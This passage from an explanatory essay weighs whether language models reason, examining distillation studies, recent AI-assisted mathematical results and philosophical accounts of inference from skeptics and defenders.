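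The model seems to have recombined known results, but that doesn't rule out reasoning, since most human proofs do the same. It took its tools from the earlier papers, but it still had to choose among them and make the estimates fit together. Nobody had done this before, so the model couldn't have recalled it. The result doesn't settle whether a model can produce the kind of new theory that Gowers had expected a proof of the conjecture to need. He was relieved to learn that the model had instead found a counterexample, which he could more easily imagine coming from persistence and luck.

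### The results that followed

Much more evidence arrived within months. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that a model whose training began on August 28 had, by September 21, resolved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and more than 100 other long-standing problems. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a public repository with protocols for revising and citing the papers. It also promises better citations in future releases. Wood had criticized the citations in the unit distance proof.

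Most of these results came from one prompt to one agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, and the model had tried roughly 4,000 problems. Knowing the number of attempts partly answers Wood's complaint about unseen failures. The model produced roughly one family of results for every 11 problems it tried, which is far from reliable but a rate far too high to be luck.

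In May, Gowers bet that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected. The Navier–Stokes result alone strongly supports his prediction, and OpenAI says the other problems its model had resolved by September come from most areas of mathematics.

The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's Claude models. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes about 17 million lines of Lean code and no human-readable paper. The Lean community certified the code the next day.

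This result is a greater achievement than the unit distance proof, but it is weaker evidence that models reason by themselves. Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the direction came from him. The Lean check establishes that the final steps are valid, but it doesn't show whether Alpöge or Claude thought of them.

### Whether students could do the same

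None of these results comes from a small student trained on a larger model's traces, and there seems to be no published test of such a student on comparable open problems. The closest evidence is probably how Hu and colleagues' student performed on competitions held after its teacher's release. Those problems were new to the student, but the people who wrote them had solutions, and talented high-school students can solve them in a few hours.

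A small student's success rate on open problems would presumably be lower than the 0.4% that Rybin estimates for GPT-5.5 Pro, so a total failure would be weak evidence that the student had not learned to reason. The unit distance problem is also no longer a reliable test, because future students and their base models may have trained on the published proof.

Gowers's hints suggest a more sensitive measure. Researchers could give a student model more and more help with a newly solved problem and record how much it needs to finish the proof. If distillation taught the student to reason, it should need less help than its base model, even if it never solves an open problem alone.

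## The arguments skeptics and defenders draw

Melanie Mitchell summed up the research for Quanta Magazine in three points. Training models to write long traces makes them more accurate. The text of a trace isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model. And much of the text isn't useful, since researchers can take it out. Skeptics and defenders can both accept these points. They disagree about what follows from them, which is easier to judge when the premises are written out.

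### Learning by imitation

1. Distillation trains a student only to predict the tokens its teacher wrote.
2. A model that learns only by predicting text can only reproduce text like the text it has seen.
3. Reproducing familiar text isn't reasoning.
4. So a distilled student doesn't reason.

The best version of this argument comes from Kambhampati (2024), whose *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* describes what language models do as approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model rebuilds a likely text word by word, so it can write something new or garble something it has memorized. Student models solving problems they have never seen therefore doesn't refute the argument, because approximate retrieval would produce novel text too. Kambhampati draws a comparison with the interview question about why manhole covers are round, which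 may once have tested a candidate's reasoning but now mostly shows who has practiced on lists of interview questions. In his view, fine-tuning a model on solved planning problems similarly turns planning into retrieval from memory.

Kambhampati's evidence was that GPT-4 solved about 30% of problems in Blocks World, where a planner has to restack blocks, and that its score fell sharply when his group disguised the names of the objects and actions. Ordinary planning programs could still solve the disguised problems. This is good evidence about GPT-4, but newer models could generally handle competition problems whose terms Golikov and colleagues had disguised. In 2026, Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models are "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching.

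In *Parrot Mind*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2023) argue against the premise that predicting text can teach a model only to reproduce it. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows $10^{20}$ possible five-token sequences, while GPT-3 had only about $10^{11}$ parameters. A model can't store a separate continuation for every sequence, so it must exploit some structure in the text. They propose that it learns templates, the parts of a solution that stay the same across problems of one type, and fills them in with the details of each problem.

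Their example is an old Chinese puzzle that gives the number of heads and legs in a group of chickens and rabbits. If there are 8 heads and 22 legs, the solver writes $x + y = 8$ and $2x + 4y = 22$, where $x$ is the number of chickens and $y$ the number of rabbits, and gets five chickens and three rabbits. A model that can set up these equations, put the right numbers in them and solve them can do every puzzle of this type. Templates can also nest, which would let a model combine methods it had learned separately.

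People also learn procedures by copying, and a child who learned long division from worked examples can still divide. Ho and colleagues saw something similar in their student models, which recognized the cues in a type of problem and imitated the way the teacher split it into smaller tasks. They think student models learn mainly from the structure of the teacher's text rather than its exact wording. Magister and colleagues' calculator test also suggested that their student model often chose the right operations.

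A skeptic can reply that filling in templates is what approximate retrieval means. The two sides then agree on the mechanism and disagree about what to call it, unless they look at problems the template doesn't fit. Huang et al.'s altered competition problems are an example, and models did worse on them. Only tests like these can show how well a student model's methods generalize, because the training objective is the same whether they generalize or not.

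Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, offer a more careful argument from training. They distinguish inference from association. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Norwegian fish dish, will feel queasy at the smell even after learning that poison caused the vomiting. Associations change through repeated exposure to one thing without the other, or through rewards and punishments that give one of them a new value, but not through reasons. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that further training on text changes a model in the first way and that training on human ratings changes it in the second. They conclude that if language models think at all, they probably only associate.

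How someone acquires a skill doesn't settle what kind of skill it is. A teacher can drill a pupil in algebra with praise and correction, and the pupil can still learn to reason about equations. People can also correct a model by telling it something. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this is especially tricky to classify, although they deny that it counts as changing the model through reasons. When Gemini 3 Flash corrected a planted error in Aravindan and Kejriwal's tests, it had to compare the false line with the original problem, which is hard to describe as association alone.

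### Cheap elicitation

1. A few thousand worked solutions, or fewer, can greatly improve a base model's scores on hard problems.
2. So few examples can't teach a model to reason from nothing.
3. So the base model could already reason, and distillation only drew the ability out.

Hu and colleagues' student model is the strongest evidence for this argument, because it improved so much from only 920 traces. Yu and colleagues' student models improved almost as much from solutions with wrong answers as from solutions with correct ones, which makes it less likely that they were learning new mathematics.

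The examples may be few, but they are long. If Hu and colleagues' 920 traces were as long as the average mathematics trace in DeepSeek's own training data, they contained over five million tokens, with many demonstrations of how to check a result or abandon an approach. The base model may also have had the ability only because it had already been trained on reasoning traces. The pre-training data for DeepSeek's base model, for example, contained many of them.

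Researchers' choice of verbs can obscure whether a student model learned to reason from its teacher or already had the ability. In a single paper, Ho and colleagues write that their method elicits reasoning, unlocks capabilities and transfers them from the teacher. "Elicit" and "unlock" suggest that the student already had the ability, while "transfer" suggests that it came from the teacher. Their explanation leans toward learning, since they write that chain-of-thought reasoning, a prime example of an emergent ability, can pass to much smaller models "under certain domains," and that explicit teaching can make such abilities emerge.

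When a small amount of distillation training lets a model solve more problems, defenders conclude that the base model could already reason, while skeptics conclude that the student learned only a format. But a format doesn't supply answers, so if the student learned only to write long, self-correcting text, whatever solved the extra AIME problems was already in the base model. Skeptics then have to argue that this, too, was retrieval, which is a claim about pre-training that distillation experiments can't test. Defenders have the same difficulty, because finding that an ability was in the base model doesn't show whether it was reasoning.

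The skeptical reading also undercuts the argument from imitation. If the student learned only a format from its teacher, it didn't get its solutions by copying the teacher. Someone who holds both views has to say that the student copies its format from the teacher and its solutions from its earlier training data.

### Meaningless steps

1. Models trained on irrelevant traces do about as well as models trained on correct ones.
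2. If the meaning of a trace helped to produce the answer, irrelevant traces would work less well.
3. So the meaning of a trace doesn't help to produce the answer, and the trace isn't reasoning.
4. So the model doesn't reason.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) defend something close to the third line, but not the fourth, in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They use "intermediate tokens" as a neutral name for the text of a trace. They accept that this text improves accuracy and can sometimes make sense, but think that when it does make sense, this may be a coincidence that arises because the training data contain so much human reasoning. They ask whether the question and the trace together lead to the answer in any logical way, and set aside whether models reason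 as people do, which they consider hard to define.

Some of their concern is practical. In another study by the group, participants couldn't check a model's answers themselves, and seeing the trace or a summary of it made them more likely to accept a wrong answer. This is a good reason not to present traces as explanations, even if models do reason.

The first premise holds for only some tasks. Irrelevant traces worked very well for small models solving mazes, but not for long arithmetic problems or a larger pretrained model. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite the Berkeley finding that student models still learned from traces with many wrong digits, but shuffling the steps removed most of the benefit.

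The argument has a bigger problem in its last step, which goes from "the trace is not the reasoning" to "there is no reasoning." These are different claims, and evidence for the first may count against the second. If a successful maze model's traces had nothing to do with the maze it was solving, the network must have found the path by some internal computation. That could have been a search or a set of shortcuts, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves note that people's explanations of their own thinking may shed little light on how they reached a conclusion, but that doesn't mean people don't reason.

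Their argument about R1's "aha" moment is too strong. They say that a model has no internal state that could suddenly change, and that after it writes "aha" the only difference is one more token in its context. The model's later output does depend only on the text so far, but what the network computes at each position stays available at later positions. This is how rows of dots could help Pfau and colleagues' models add numbers. A model could likewise detect an error, write "aha" and keep using the result of that detection. Experiments would be needed to show whether R1 did so.

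If the steps aren't an argument, they must help in some other way. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that they work as prompt augmentations, extra text that makes a model more likely to solve a task. For a task $T$ and extra text $PA$, they write

$$P(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T + PA),\, T)) > P(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T),\, T))$$

where $\text{LLM}(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$ and $\text{Sol}(y, T)$ means that $y$ solves $T$. They point out that such text needn't make sense to people, since strings of gibberish can get models to break their safety rules. But the inequality is true of any text that helps, including a valid derivation. Adding "two cans hold six balls" to the tennis ball problem presumably makes the answer 11 more likely, and it does so by stating a correct step. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with reasoning in the trace.

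Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI makes the opposite mistake. He told Quanta Magazine that the model behind the unit distance proof "is reasoning like a human would," and that anyone could look at its chain of thought. But OpenAI had released only a rewritten summary. Even the original text wouldn't establish his claim, because a model trained on human writing could produce human-sounding steps whatever it was doing internally.

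### Wishful names

The dispute over names is much older than language models. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about his colleagues' vocabulary in a 1976 paper, *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his warning against "wishful mnemonics." A programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to prove, and may mislead other people and himself. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. Mitchell extends the warning to the names of tests. A program can beat people on a "reading comprehension" benchmark by exploiting shortcuts, without having a general ability to comprehend what it reads.

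"Reasoning model" and "chain of thought" are wishful names by this standard, but so are some of the skeptics' terms. "Retrieval" implies that the answer was stored somewhere, and the unit distance proof wasn't. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) proposes treating reasoning in language models as nothing more than inference under uncertainty, which has measurable properties. But "inference" has some of the same problem, because engineers already use the word for running a model to generate text, and Gottlieb and colleagues point out that whether this is really inference is part of the question.

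### From results to reasoning

1. Models solve problems that require reasoning.
2. Anything that solves a problem that requires reasoning must reason.
3. So models reason.

This is the defenders' simplest argument, and the results of 2026 make it strongest, because a model can't recite a proof that nobody has written. Bubeck thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to explain away their successes.

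The argument's weakness is that "requires reasoning" is ambiguous. If it means that people need to reason to do the task, Deep Blue is a counterexample to the second premise, at least for anyone who doesn't count search as reasoning. A person has to reason to play chess at Garry Kasparov's level, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, relied on brute-force search. If it means that no other method could work, the first premise needs a separate defense, and many people would have wrongly accepted that premise about chess.

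But Kambhampati can't easily use the chess comparison to deny that models reason. He writes that principled reasoning often involves difficult search, and he contrasts language models with planning programs that find valid plans. By that standard, Deep Blue did reason about chess, in a way no person could. The comparison would then show only that impressive results don't require a humanlike method.

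Deep Blue also played only chess. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that large language models are the only AI systems with substantial success at reasoning across many domains, such as causation, logic and mathematics. A special method can explain success at one game much more easily than success in dozens of unrelated fields. Brute force is also a poor explanation for the unit distance proof, because there are far too many possible proofs to try. *Language and Thought* adds that even a model that answers by reciting a text first has to solve the hard problem of choosing which one.

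Gottlieb and colleagues raise a subtler objection, that a language model might have an ability that depends on inference without the model as a whole making inferences. Human vision is similar. The visual system infers the shape of the world from ambiguous signals, but we wouldn't say that a person infers anything just by looking at a chair. The objection matters if the question is whether models have minds, but less if it is only whether a sound process produced the answer.

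### What inference might require

On some philosophical accounts, no result could prove that a model reasons. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, considers someone who remembers that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. He argues that this counts as inference only if the person takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws it for that reason. It isn't enough for one thought to cause another. A habitually depressed person who notices that he is having fun may at once think of all the suffering in the world without inferring it from the fact that he is having fun.

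Boghossian uses the requirement to explain why an ordinary person couldn't infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but nobody could see that without the proof. Similarly, a model that settles on the right answer before writing any steps has inferred it in this sense only if it worked through something internally and took that to support the answer, which the correct answer alone can't show.

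In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) object that Boghossian's account of reasoning demands too much. Children and animals seem to reason, but may have no concept of one claim supporting another. Boghossian had raised this worry himself, using the example of a boy playing hide-and-seek. The boy sees his friend's bicycle against a tree, thinks his friend wouldn't have left it where he was hiding, and decides his friend must be behind the hedge.

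The requirement may also lead to an infinite regress. If the belief that the premises support the conclusion is itself a premise, the thinker needs a further belief that the enlarged set supports the conclusion, and so on. In later work, Boghossian acknowledges that quick inferences like the one about rain don't seem to include a separate state of taking one thing to support another.

McHugh and Way find it plausible that inference only requires a thinker to treat the premises as supporting the conclusion, without representing them as support. Experimenters can look for this in a model by changing a step in its reasoning. If the model treats the step as support, its answer should change too, unless it detects the error and rejects the step. The tests with planted errors found both responses. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, also require less than Boghossian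 does. On their account, the core of inference is a transition between structured mental representations, guided by a rule built into the system. Checking whether a model meets this account would require looking inside the network, and Gottlieb and colleagues cite evidence that transformers have only a limited form of the necessary structure.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also allow that a system can have a rule and often fail to follow it. A mistake doesn't show that no inference took place, either. As Gottlieb and colleagues put it, a teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's homework doesn't conclude that the student made none. So a model's failures on long puzzles are no safer a basis for concluding that it can't reason than its successes are for concluding that it can.

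Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose lab published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. A system can be reliable without reasoning, as a pocket calculator is, and people often reason unreliably. Mitchell points out that AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structure, is useful even though nobody knows what statistical associations it relies on. But she also wants models to be right for the right reasons, so that people can trust them outside fields like mathematics and programming. Bubeck's focus on results works well for a proof, which other people can check, but it helps less with a medical question if the patient can't tell whether the answer is right.
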